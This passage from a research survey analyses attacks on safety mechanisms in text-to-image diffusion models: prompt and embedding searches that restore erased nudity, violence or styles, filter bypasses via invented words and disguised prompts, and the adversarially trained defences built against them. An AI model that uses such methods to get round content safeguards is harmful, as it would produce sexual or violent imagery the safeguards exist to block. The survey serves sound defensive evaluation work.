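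Prompt length made a large difference. Against ESD, the nudity search succeeded for 14.74% of the prompts with 8 tokens, 35.79% with 16, 29.47% with 38 and 20% with 77, the most that CLIP's encoder accepts. Eight tokens may be too few to get close to the target, while longer prompts leave more combinations to search. No single length is best in general, since the violence search against ESD succeeded more often with 77 tokens (54%) than with 16 (39%). The main nudity results use 16 tokens, the best length against ESD on these same 95 prompts, so they slightly overstate the success rate.

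The search algorithm also mattered. Tsai and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with PEZ, the gradient method that Prompting4Debugging uses, and kept the same targets. Both reached 94% for nudity on the unconstrained model. PEZ did worse than the genetic algorithm on ESD, at 12% compared with 36%, but better with a negative prompt, at 57% compared with 35%. A prompt's distance from the target is therefore a poor predictor of which mechanism it will defeat.

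The violence results also depended on the sentence pairs. With 20 pairs, all about blood, ESD failed on 66% of the prompts. Adding 10 pairs about firearms and robbery lowered the failure rate to 54%. Tsai and colleagues suggest that Q16 detects blood especially easily. If so, the prompts based on the broader set of pairs may have produced violent images that Q16 missed.

Adding Stable Diffusion's image checker to the unconstrained model cut the nudity rate from 94% to 31%, but the violence rate only from 96% to 83%. This fits Rando and colleagues' finding that all the checker's stored concepts were sexual. Tsai and colleagues also tried some of the prompts on commercial image services in September 2023 and obtained inappropriate images. This result applies only to the services as they were then.

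### Why these rates aren't comparable with Prompting4Debugging's

For ESD and nudity, Chin and colleagues report a failure rate of 67%, while Tsai and colleagues report 36%, or 56% with three searches. These rates measure different things because Chin and colleagues counted failures only among each model's ideal prompts, whereas Tsai and colleagues used the same 95 prompts for all models, including 12 that made ESD fail without any change.

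After one search, 34 of the 95 prompts failed on ESD. These may include some of the 12 that had failed before the search, so between 22 and 34 of the 83 prompts that ESD had handled safely now failed, or 27% to 41%. Even this corrected range isn't comparable with 67%, because Chin and colleagues made three images per prompt and used NudeNet's older classifier with a low threshold. Tsai and colleagues show a generally safe image that this classifier marks as unsafe.

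Ring-A-Bell also tests the P4D-N variant of Prompting4Debugging on its own prompts. In the comparison where Ring-A-Bell's figures match its main single-search results under the stricter judge, P4D-N succeeded on 21% of the prompts against ESD and Ring-A-Bell on 36%. Against SLD's maximum setting, the rates were 13% and 42%. The comparison under the other judge is hard to use because the row labels contradict the text and Ring-A-Bell's figures are identical to its any-of-three results under the stricter judge.

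P4D-N does worse than Ring-A-Bell even though only P4D-N has access to the model. P4D-N tries to reproduce the picture that the unconstrained model makes from the starting prompt. For 47% of these prompts, that picture contained no nudity by the stricter standard, so even a perfect reproduction would count as a failed search. Ring-A-Bell adds the concept to the prompt regardless of what the original picture shows.

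### Other routes through the same text encoder

ESD, SLD and negative prompts all leave the text encoder unchanged, so other token sequences can still carry the concept to the noise predictor. Because the original model and its protected versions share this encoder, one search in it can find prompts for all of them. Tsai and colleagues also did this with harmless concepts, getting ESD models to draw cars and imitate Van Gogh again, but they give only example pictures and no success rates.

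Word filters have a similar weakness. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that invented words generated by another search method often got past a keyword filter. A filter that classifies the text's features caught many more of them.

If the text encoder leaves these routes open, changing it should help. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains the encoder so that prompts with the concept become hard to distinguish from similar prompts without the concept. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts succeeded 98% of the time without protection, 26% against ESD and never against TEA. They succeeded 0.9% of the time against each of two other methods that retrain the text encoder, one of which trains on searched prompts.

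Farashah and colleagues conclude that erasure in the text encoder is more robust, but their results include exceptions. Safe-CLIP changes the text encoder and still failed 65% of the time, while GLoCE changes the image generator and never failed. The searched prompts were also designed for the original encoder, so they may stop working on a retrained encoder just because it gives them different embeddings. Testing for this requires a search with access to the new encoder. In such a test on models with ten celebrities erased, 0.8% of 250 images showed an erased person with TEA, compared with 16% with ESD.

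Part of the difficulty is that information about a concept spreads to the words after it. CLIP's encoder lets each position draw on the words before it, so in "a snowy road through a forest" the numbers for "forest" also carry information about snow. Farashah and colleagues retrained the encoder only at the positions of the concept's own words. Prompts from a different search method, MMA-Diffusion, then succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 1% when the retraining covered all positions. Ring-A-Bell's prompts failed in both cases, so a test that used only those prompts would have missed this weakness.

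The concept vector can also serve as a defense. *DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) subtracts average differences of the same kind from every prompt's embedding and suppresses related features during generation. This reduced the number of unsafe images by 62% on Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts, its weakest result on any test set. ESD reduced the number by only 1.5%, whereas Tsai and colleagues' figures imply a 44% reduction for ESD. The gap may be because Tan and colleagues had ESD erase seven concepts at once and used a vision-language model as the judge.

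### Newer models with other encoders

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has one text encoder. FLUX.1, a newer open model, uses CLIP for a summary of the prompt and a language model called T5 for the individual tokens. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses T5 and two versions of CLIP. A search in one CLIP encoder therefore covers only part of the text information that FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 receive.

In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) computed the nudity vector from Ring-A-Bell's 50 pairs in both CLIP and T5, then looked for the nearest words. In CLIP these were all about nudity or undress, while in T5 they were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline". They conclude that the method doesn't transfer directly, because T5 represents whole sentences rather than similarities between words. This explains why word-level search struggles in T5, but it doesn't rule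 out other ways of reaching the concept. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) likewise attributes weaker results on FLUX.1 to using prompts found by searching Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder.

Success rates on newer models vary widely even without protection:

| Test | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues, NudeNet | 38% | 72% |
| Farashah and colleagues, LlavaGuard | – | 47% |
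| Kumar and colleagues | 58% | 28% |

The last row comes from *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Ring-A-Bell to newer models. The two teams disagree about which model is more vulnerable.

After Farashah and colleagues installed their retrained encoders in FLUX.1, they found that images NudeNet still flagged showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. The rate with these encoders was 48% according to NudeNet but 16% according to LlavaGuard. Their percentages are consistent with a list of 107 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and another of 79 for the two newer models, so the 98% and 38% rates for the two Stable Diffusion versions aren't directly comparable. The example prompts for version 3.5 are ordinary English sentences that explicitly mention nudity, not the garbled strings that the search usually produces.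 A high rate on such prompts shows that the model follows plain requests, but reveals little about whether its encoders also link obscure strings to nudity.

Kumar and colleagues put their safety mechanism in the layer that passes text information to the image generator, where they can switch off features linked to a concept. The mechanism reduced the prompts' success rate to 25% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 16% on FLUX.1. On two Infinity models, which build images by predicting tokens instead of removing noise, it cut the rate from 36% to 21% on one and from 56% to 20% on the other. Some prompts still work even though all the text passes through this layer, but these rates also include any mistakes by the judge.

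Because Ring-A-Bell's prompts don't depend on the model under test, researchers can download them. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses the published lists of 16-, 38- and 77-token prompts to test concept erasure in newer models. Like Prompting4Debugging's prompts, the search results have become a fixed list, in this case one made for an older encoder.

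## UnlearnDiffAtk and the models hardened against it

Zhang and colleagues published UnlearnDiffAtk in October 2023, the same month as Ring-A-Bell, and presented it at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024. It takes a picture of the unwanted content and searches for text that helps the protected model predict the noise in that picture. The search requires the protected model's weights but not the unconstrained model, whereas Ring-A-Bell searches without the protected model. Within a year, several teams had trained models to resist searches of this kind.

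### The classifier inside an image generator

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to captioned pictures, and the right caption makes this easier. The model can therefore also be used as a *diffusion classifier*. A program adds noise to a picture, has the model predict that noise under several candidate captions, and picks the caption with the smallest error.

The justification starts from Bayes' rule. The probability that caption $c_i$ belongs to picture $x$ is

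$$p_\theta(c_i\mid x)=\frac{p(c_i)\,p_\theta(x\mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p_\theta(x\mid c_j)}$$

If all captions are equally likely beforehand, the factors $p(c_i)$ and $p(c_j)$ cancel. The remaining term, $p_\theta(x\mid c_i)$, is the probability that the model generates this picture from that caption. Nobody can compute it directly, but the prediction error gives an approximation:

$$p_\theta(x\mid c_i)\approx k\,e^{-E_i},\qquad E_i=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_i,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

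The constant $k$ cancels too. Suppose the error is 3 with the caption "a harbor at dawn" and 4 with "a bowl of fruit", and these are the only candidates. The first caption then has probability $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{-4})$, or 73%.

UnlearnDiffAtk applies this to a target picture that shows the erased content. It treats the prompt it is looking for, $c'$, as one of the captions and tries to make that caption as probable as possible according to the protected model, whose weights are $\theta'$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-E'}$, where $E'$ is the error with $c'$, gives

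$$p_{\theta'}(c'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{E'}\sum_j e^{-E_j}}$$

The sum now covers only the other captions, and changing $c'$ has no effect on their errors. The probability therefore rises whenever $E'$ falls. In the example, cutting the first error from 3 to 2 raises the probability from 73% to 88%. The program can ignore the other captions and solve

$$\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c',t)\rVert^2\right]$$

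Zhang and colleagues use a longer derivation that replaces each term with an upper bound separating $c'$ from the other captions. Their appendix shows that the result is exact if there is only one other caption. The rearrangement above is exact for any fixed set of other captions, so the only approximation is the one linking probability to prediction error.

The final objective is the ordinary training loss, which textual inversion also uses, but UnlearnDiffAtk searches for real tokens instead of a free embedding. It keeps the original prompt and puts five new tokens in front of it, or three for styles and objects.

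UnlearnDiffAtk needs no second diffusion model because its target is $\epsilon$, the noise that the program added. Prompting4Debugging has to compute its target with the unconstrained model for every new noisy grid. In UnlearnDiffAtk, the information about the erased content comes from the picture, which can be from any source, including the internet. Zhang and colleagues generated the pictures for their main experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4, but pictures from version 2.1 worked about as well against ESD. The success rate went from 76% to 74% for nudity and stayed at 60% for churches. Developers who have no unconstrained version of their model can therefore still use this search.

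### Results on concepts, styles and objects

For unsafe content, Zhang and colleagues started from I2P prompts and tested three protected models. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced an unwanted image, first for Prompting4Debugging and then for UnlearnDiffAtk. The researchers used NudeNet to detect nudity and Q16 to detect the other two categories.

| Category | Prompts | ESD | Forget-Me-Not | SLD maximum |
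|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 142 | 70 / 76 | 98 / 98 | 77 / 82 |
| Violence | 756 | 81 / 81 | 86 / 84 | 62 / 63 |
| Illegal activity | 727 | 86 / 85 | 88 / 87 | 82 / 83 |

UnlearnDiffAtk and Prompting4Debugging have nearly equal success rates outside nudity. For nudity on ESD, they differ by nine prompts out of 142, which is no larger than the effect of changing the number of added tokens. Across seven token counts, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate varied from 71% to 76% and Prompting4Debugging's from 65% to 73%.

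The tests for styles and objects used 50 prompts for each erased item. An image classifier was used to check whether the item had come back, and a painting counted as a Van Gogh only if the classifier ranked Van Gogh first among 129 styles. In this table, P4D stands for Prompting4Debugging and UDA for UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Erased item | ESD, no search | ESD, P4D | ESD, UDA | Forget-Me-Not, no search | Forget-Me-Not, P4D | Forget-Me-Not, UDA |
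|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 30% | 32% | 10% | 54% | 56% |
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% | 52% | 98% | 96% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 28% | 36% | 42% | 96% | 100% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% | 40% | 98% | 98% |

In the Van Gogh test, Concept Ablation failed on 12% of the prompts without a search, 68% with Prompting4Debugging and 77% with UnlearnDiffAtk. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which computes new weights with a formula instead of training them, failed on 62% without a search, 98% with Prompting4Debugging and 94% with UnlearnDiffAtk. The style results depend heavily on what counts as a success. When Van Gogh only had to be among the classifier's top three choices, ESD's rate was 16% without a search and 76% with UnlearnDiffAtk.

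UnlearnDiffAtk's clearest advantage is speed. On one GPU, it took 26 minutes per prompt for unsafe content, compared with 35 for Prompting4Debugging. The times were 39 and 51 minutes for styles, and 31 and 44 for objects. UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't need the unconstrained model that Prompting4Debugging runs, but this saves only about a quarter of the time, probably because Prompting4Debugging never has to compute gradients through that model.

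### Forty random tries

The success rates include prompts that produced the unwanted content without any change. For ESD and nudity, these were 29 of the 142 prompts, or 20%. UnlearnDiffAtk raised the total to 108, so it succeeded on 79 of the 113 prompts that ESD had handled safely, or 70%. Prompting4Debugging succeeded on 62% of those 113.

The appendix also has a control that Chin and colleagues' study lacked. Zhang and colleagues added random text to each prompt, with up to 40 tries, the same as the number of steps in the searches. This brought the total failure rate to 58%. If they counted the original failures in the same way, random text succeeded on 53 of the 113 prompts (47%), and repeated tries alone account for about two thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's success against ESD.

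Zhang and colleagues also tried changing only the random seed and report a rate of 14%. This rate is per image, while the others are per prompt, so the lower figure doesn't show that changing the seed is less effective. Over 40 seeds, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image could be anywhere from 14% to 100%, and they don't report it.

### Training against the search

Defenders of image classifiers had long used *adversarial training*, in which a program looks for inputs that fool the model and trains the model on them. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, already combined concept erasure with adversarial prompts in November 2023. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, a team with the same lead author as UnlearnDiffAtk, studied the combination more systematically. They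 called their method AdvUnlearn and wrote it as a two-level problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{where}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\,\text{near}\,c}\;\ell_{\text{search}}(\theta,c')$$

In the inner problem, the weights $\theta$ are fixed and the attacker finds the altered prompt $c^*$ that best brings back the erased concept $c$. In the outer problem, the defender adjusts the weights to erase whatever $c^*$ produces. Each change to the weights can open a new way around the erasure, so training alternates between the two problems, running a new 30-step search before each of 1,000 updates. At 79 seconds per update, this takes about 22 hours on one GPU. One-step searches cut the time to under three and a half hours, but attacks on the resulting model succeed somewhat more often (29% instead of 21%).

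Zhang and colleagues used ESD's loss for the outer problem and Prompting4Debugging's for the inner one. The next table shows how they arrived at the final version. The success rate is for UnlearnDiffAtk on nudity prompts, all of which worked on the unconstrained model. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photos, so lower is better.

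| Model | Part that training changes | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | Noise predictor | 73% | 18.2 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 4% | 59.1 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Noise predictor | 43% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Noise predictor | 65% | 19.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21% | 19.3 |

Plain adversarial training protected the model but damaged ordinary pictures. AdvUnlearn therefore adds a penalty for departing from the original model's noise predictions on 243 harmless prompts. Training the noise predictor with this penalty sacrificed most of the protection, while training the text encoder with it kept both the protection and the picture quality. The attack's success rate fell from 73% to 21%, with an FID 2.6 points above the original model's. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, fell from 0.311 to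 0.290. For Van Gogh's style, the attack's success rate fell from 36% with ESD to 2%, and for churches from 60% to 6%.

ESD applied to the text encoder (third row) had the lowest success rate in the table, even without adversarial training, but its FID of 59.1 indicates poor image quality. A model can withstand a search because it has become bad at generating images, so a success rate means little without a measure of image quality.

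The hardened text encoder also works in other models that use the same kind of encoder, though it is less effective the more they differ from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It reduced the attack's success rate from 96% to 16% in version 1.5, but only from 90% to 61% in DreamShaper, a customized model.

Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure, or RECE, replaces the slow inner search with a formula. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from UCE, which edits the matrices $W_i$ that carry text embeddings into the cross-attention layers. After the edit, the word "nudity" has the same effect as an empty prompt. RECE then computes which other embedding $c'$ would now have the effect that the original one, $c$, had before:

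$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

This has an exact solution, so no step-by-step search is needed. The last term keeps $c'$ small, because erasing a large embedding disturbs unrelated concepts more. The program then erases $c'$ in the same way as $c$ and repeats the process. The procedure takes 3.4 seconds in total, compared with about an hour for ESD. In Gong and colleagues' test, the derived embeddings stopped producing nudity after three rounds. The researchers stopped there because more rounds would only have harmed other pictures.

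RECE gave much less protection against searches that use the model's weights. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 65% of the nudity prompts against RECE, compared with 80% against UCE and 66% against ESD, which has no adversarial training. The difference between RECE and ESD is a single prompt. Prompting4Debugging also succeeded on 65% against RECE. RECE did far better against Ring-A-Bell, which succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 33% against UCE and 70% against ESD.

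### Hardened models under a different search

Zhang and colleagues describe UnlearnDiffAtk as unseen because AdvUnlearn was trained on a different search. But both searches use gradients to add text in front of a prompt, and their losses differ only in whether the target is the added noise or the original model's estimate of it. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) provides a more independent test. It applies textual inversion to protected models, using pictures of the erased concept. Textual inversion searches for an embedding, which, unlike a prompt, isn't limited to real tokens.

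*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) ran all three kinds of search on hardened models, including its own and RACE, which Kim, Min and Yang built in *R.A.C.E* by training against adversarial text embeddings. The test used 95 nudity prompts from I2P, chosen by the same rule as in the Ring-A-Bell study. *BARRIER* (2026) later used the same setup to test an erasure method that involves no adversarial training. The table gives the success rate of each search as a percentage.

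| Model | Original prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Embedding search | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 75 | 90 | 91 | 95 | 14.1 |
| ESD | 3 | 43 | 36 | 86 | 14.5 |
| RACE | 3 | 31 | 12 | 83 | 20.3 |
| RECE | 4 | 53 | 9 | 46 | 14.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1 | 3 | 0 | 66 | 15.8 |
| STEREO | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 15.7 |
| BARRIER | 3 | 38 | 17 | 14 | 16.6 |

AdvUnlearn stopped nearly every prompt found by search, but two thirds of the attempts with a learned embedding succeeded. A developer who had tested it only with prompts would have called it almost perfectly safe. Relying on that test repeats the mistake made with I2P, with the search used in training replacing the fixed list of prompts. A low success rate shows only that the model handles the kind of inputs that search finds, and the developer had already trained the model against those.

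It is uncertain how vulnerable AdvUnlearn is to embedding search. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, embedding search succeeded on 39% of the nudity prompts and 24% of the tench prompts. Srivatsan and colleagues measured 66% and 91%. For tench, Zhang and colleagues used 50 varied prompts, while Srivatsan and colleagues made 500 images from a single sentence, which may explain part of the difference. But in both studies, embedding search did better against AdvUnlearn than any search for prompts.

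STEREO's 4% needs the same caution, because the embedding test is the kind of search that STEREO trained on, although Srivatsan and colleagues used different pictures for training and testing. STEREO's first stage repeatedly erases the concept and runs an embedding search for whatever remains. The second stage goes back to the original model and erases the concept once, steering away from two of the embeddings found and towards harmless "anchor" prompts. When the concept is parachutes, for example, the anchor might be a parachute in the sky, which preserves the sky. With no searched embeddings in the second stage, the success rate was 46%. Using one embedding reduced it to 8%, and using two reduced it to 4%.

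*BARRIER* attributes the lower attack success rates against AdvUnlearn and STEREO to their having been "optimized directly against these attacks". That fits the results for searched prompts. But embedding search succeeds 66% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 14% against BARRIER, which had no such training. Training against one search therefore gave AdvUnlearn no general advantage over BARRIER.

### The price in ordinary pictures

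Judged by FID, STEREO's protection seems to do little harm to image quality. Its two-stage design was meant to achieve this, because the first stage's repeated erasing, used alone, ruined the pictures (an FID of 50.3) and still let embedding search succeed 55% of the time. But FID is an average over thousands of everyday scenes, so it can miss damage to particular subjects.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found such damage in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). They erased ten objects and three art styles, one at a time, and checked whether a classifier could still recognize unrelated concepts in the edited models' pictures. It recognized 75% with UCE, 72% with RECE and only 53% with STEREO. *SuMa* (2025) also found that STEREO resisted embedding search but produced worse images, while AdvUnlearn and RACE remained vulnerable. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion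 Concept Erasure* (2026) reported that STEREO and another robust method, DUO, significantly degraded concepts they should have preserved. In nudity tests, *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) found that some models suppressed too much and failed to draw a person at all.

Newer methods try to avoid this trade-off. SuMa maps the erased concept onto a close neighbor, so that a request for a garbage truck gives a semi-trailer truck. Li et al.'s *AEGIS* corrects the training updates only where preserving other concepts would work against the erasure. They report much lower attack success rates, with FID and CLIP scores that match or beat those of earlier methods. But these two scores made STEREO look better than tests of individual concepts did, so they aren't enough to show that the trade-off is gone.

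### Removed or only hidden

Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as a permanent change to the weights. Pham and colleagues disputed this kind of claim in August 2023, before any of the prompt searches had appeared. They tested seven safety mechanisms, including Safe Latent Diffusion, and found that all of them worked when a prompt named the unwanted concept but failed against embedding search. On average, a classifier recognized erased objects in 10% of the pictures before the search and 58% after it. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods "are only effective against their chosen inputs". On this view, erasure removes the link between a concept and certain words, but the model can still draw the concept.

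UCE, for example, changes only how text enters the image generator, and RECE's formula finds another embedding that brings nudity back. The result also depends on which word is erased. Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from the word "nudity" with the unconstrained model and counted 89 female body parts and one male body part. After RECE erased what that word stood for, exposed female parts in I2P images fell by 96%, from 204 to 8, while male parts fell by only 82%, from 56 to 10.

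*Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* found internal signals related to the erased concept that erasure had switched off and attacks could switch on again. AdvUnlearn doesn't change the noise predictor, so the predictor can still draw everything it could before. Anyone who has the model files can restore the original text encoder.

The main objection to embedding search is that it might teach the model the erased concept again. Zhang and colleagues point out that textual inversion was designed to represent things a model has never seen. Gal and colleagues did use it to add people's own cats, but their model could already draw cats. It's less clear that one embedding could supply a whole category that the model had lost.

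Lu and colleagues looked for tests that avoid this problem. In one, they used only the concept's name as the prompt but added extra noise at every generation step, which lets the picture depart further from what the model would usually produce. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 generation steps and the edited model ran the rest. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept and, in the last row, unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept. The task vector method first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction.

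| Test | UCE | ESD-u | RECE | Task vector | Gradient ascent | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 4% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Embedding search | 71% | 32% | 58% | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 27% | 17% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Extra noise | 22% | 28% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Finishing a picture | 62% | 37% | 45% | 6% | 3% | 21% |
| Unrelated concepts | 75% | 70% | 72% | 60% | 52% | 53% |

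The extra-noise result for ESD-u is the best evidence that the concept was hidden. Recognition rose from 1% to 28% even though random noise contains no information about the concept. Part of the increase comes from selection, because Lu and colleagues made several pictures at seven noise levels and kept the one closest to the concept. Seven independent tries with a 1% chance each would have only about a 7% chance of at least one success, though they may have made more than seven tries.

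Gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO come closer to removing the concept. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) likewise found that embedding search brought objects back in models edited with four other methods, but not in those edited with task vectors. Yet the models that resisted best also did worst on unrelated concepts, so some of the apparent removal may be general damage. They also fail some tests. When STEREO finished pictures that the original model had started, the concept reappeared in 21% of them, and a task vector model that had supposedly lost Van Gogh's style could still fill in a missing part of *The Starry Night*.

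Further training can also weaken erasure. *Erased but Recoverable* took models from which several methods had erased guns and trained them on four photos of a dog. For the ESD model, one common training method raised the share of prompts that produced a gun from 2% to 24%, and UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 20% to 51%. Photos of a dog can't teach a model what a gun looks like, so the ESD model must have kept that information. However, Prompting4Debugging's success rate against it fell from 47% to 24%. The paper's own method leaves the most stable parts of the network untouched during erasure. With that method, the share of prompts that produced a gun rose only from 0% to 6%, and UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 10% to 16%. The method isn't guaranteed to withstand retraining on pictures of guns.

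Farashah and colleagues define erasure as complete when inputs expressing the concept rarely produce pictures of it. By that definition, whether hiding a concept is enough depends on which inputs people can use. Customers of an online service that accepts only text can't insert embeddings, add noise between steps or retrain the model, so AdvUnlearn's 3% against searched prompts is more relevant there than its 66% against embeddings. The 66% matters more for a model that anyone can download.

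## Adversarial Nibbler: prompts that read as harmless

The searches described so far mostly produce strings of odd tokens, which matter mainly to people trying to defeat a safety mechanism. An ordinary user may instead type a plain request and get a bloody or pornographic picture. Researchers call a prompt *implicitly adversarial* if it reads as harmless but yields an unsafe image. A prompt filter strict enough to refuse such prompts would also refuse many normal requests.

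The Adversarial Nibbler contest, which began in 2023, collected prompts of this kind. In their proposal for the contest, *Adversarial Nibbler*, Parrish, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked for both "subversive" and "benign" prompts. A subversive prompt disguises a request for a harmful picture, for example by describing a red sauce that will look like blood. With a benign prompt, the user wants nothing harmful but the model produces it anyway, for example by putting a gun in a man's hands when the prompt mentions only his religion. Only benign prompts are direct evidence about accidents, but the collection includes both kinds.

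### How the contest worked

The first round of *Adversarial Nibbler* ran from July to October 2023 (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. Participants could revise the prompt as often as they liked. When they found a harmful image, they selected it and answered four questions about how the prompt worked, what the image showed, the type of harm and the group it targeted.

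A total of 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs. One participant made more than half of the attempts and over a third of the submissions, so Quaye and colleagues used only a random sample of that person's entries in parts of their analysis. The incentives, a leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop, appealed mainly to academics. Nobody in Africa entered a prompt, and website statistics suggest that about 70% of participants were in North America or Europe.

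Fourteen professional raters trained in safety policy then checked the submissions, with five raters judging each prompt-image pair. A participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe, plus a bonus for variety. The organizers expected reasonable people to disagree, so they did not use a majority vote.

### What the raters confirmed

The raters disagreed with the participants more than might be expected in a contest to find safe prompts that produce unsafe images. Quaye and colleagues counted a prompt or image as safe if at least three of the five raters called it safe, and as unsafe otherwise. By this rule, 71% of the images were unsafe, but only 53% of the prompts were safe. Their tables imply that about 470 pairs, or 31%, had a safe prompt and an unsafe image. In another 40%, both were unsafe.

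The order of the questions may have made the prompts look more harmful. Raters judged the image first, then the prompt with the image still beside it. A phrase that seems harmless by itself can look like an obvious hint to someone who has just seen the image.

The table shows how many pairs participants assigned to each type of harm, and how many the raters assigned. A pair can have several types.

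| Type of harm | Participants | At least 1 rater | At least 3 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 38 |

Raters identified almost none of the stereotypes that participants had reported. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they regard as a stereotype. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that the interface showed participants up to 12 images at once, so they could notice that every person of some nationality looked poor. The raters saw only one image, and a single picture of a poor person isn't a stereotype by itself.

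It's also unclear how many of the prompts were accidents. Participants ticked "no concrete attack used" for half of their submissions, but three or more raters chose that label for only 342 pairs, or 23%. Raters saw coded language in more than twice as many prompts as participants declared. Among the sexual images, the words most closely associated with failure were artists' names and digital art terms. Brack, Schramowski and Kersting had found the same pattern in the prompts they distilled from I2P for the contest.

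### Where classifiers and people disagreed

The organizers also ran five text classifiers and seven image classifiers on the submissions. The text classifiers passed 69% of the prompts that the raters considered unsafe. These missed cases made up 32.8% of all submissions, and 87% of them had produced an unsafe image. Quaye and colleagues conclude that people recognize intentions that classifiers miss. That is probably true, but the raters could also see the image. Perspective API, which had flagged 1.5% of I2P's prompts, flagged 0.3% of these prompts.

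The image classifiers did better and caught 86% of the unsafe images. That average is high because many of the images were sexual, and the classifiers caught over 99% of those. They caught 59% of the violent images and 33% of the images in the "other" harm category. Stable Diffusion's own image checker caught only 40% of all the unsafe images. A developer who relied on automatic judges would count sexual images fairly accurately but seriously undercount almost everything else. Quaye and colleagues recommend that people check at least some of the images when developers test a model on these prompts. They also advise against using the collection alone as a safety benchmark or to rank models.

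Harm ratings may depend on who gives them. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, had 637 people rate 1,000 of the contest's pairs for harm on a five-point scale. The raters came from 30 groups of similar size, each defined by gender, age range and ethnicity. Their agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team had chosen pairs that divided the contest's raters, so agreement on a typical image is probably higher.

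Differences between groups of raters were statistically significant but small. A woman's rating was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest difference was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57. Most of the disagreement must therefore be between individuals, and a panel with the right mix of groups would still disagree about many images.

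### FLIRT: a language model that builds on its successes

In August 2023, while the first round was still running, *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) described a way to have a language model write the prompts. The method uses *in-context learning*, in which a language model adapts to a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. The program gives the language model an instruction and a few example prompts, and the model writes a new prompt. The image model generates a picture from it, and Q16 and NudeNet check the picture. If either flags it, the new prompt can replace one of the examples, so later prompts build on earlier successes. The method requires only black-box access to the image model.

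Mehrabi and colleagues tried several rules for replacing examples. The most successful one gives a list of examples $X$ a score:

$$\text{Score}(X) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, O_i(X)$$

Each $O_i$ is an objective and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. The main objective adds up the probabilities Q16 and NudeNet assign to the examples' images being unsafe. Other objectives reward variety among the examples or low toxicity in their wording. With the main objective alone, a new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring example whenever the new prompt scores higher. If four examples score 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, a new prompt that scores 0.7 replaces the one that scored 0.4.

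A simpler rule always replaces only the most recently added example. The table compares the two rules on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the four settings of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). Each search ran for 1,000 rounds, and the figures are averages over three sets of starting prompts. "Success" is the percentage of generated prompts that led to a flagged picture, and "distinct" is the percentage that weren't repeats.

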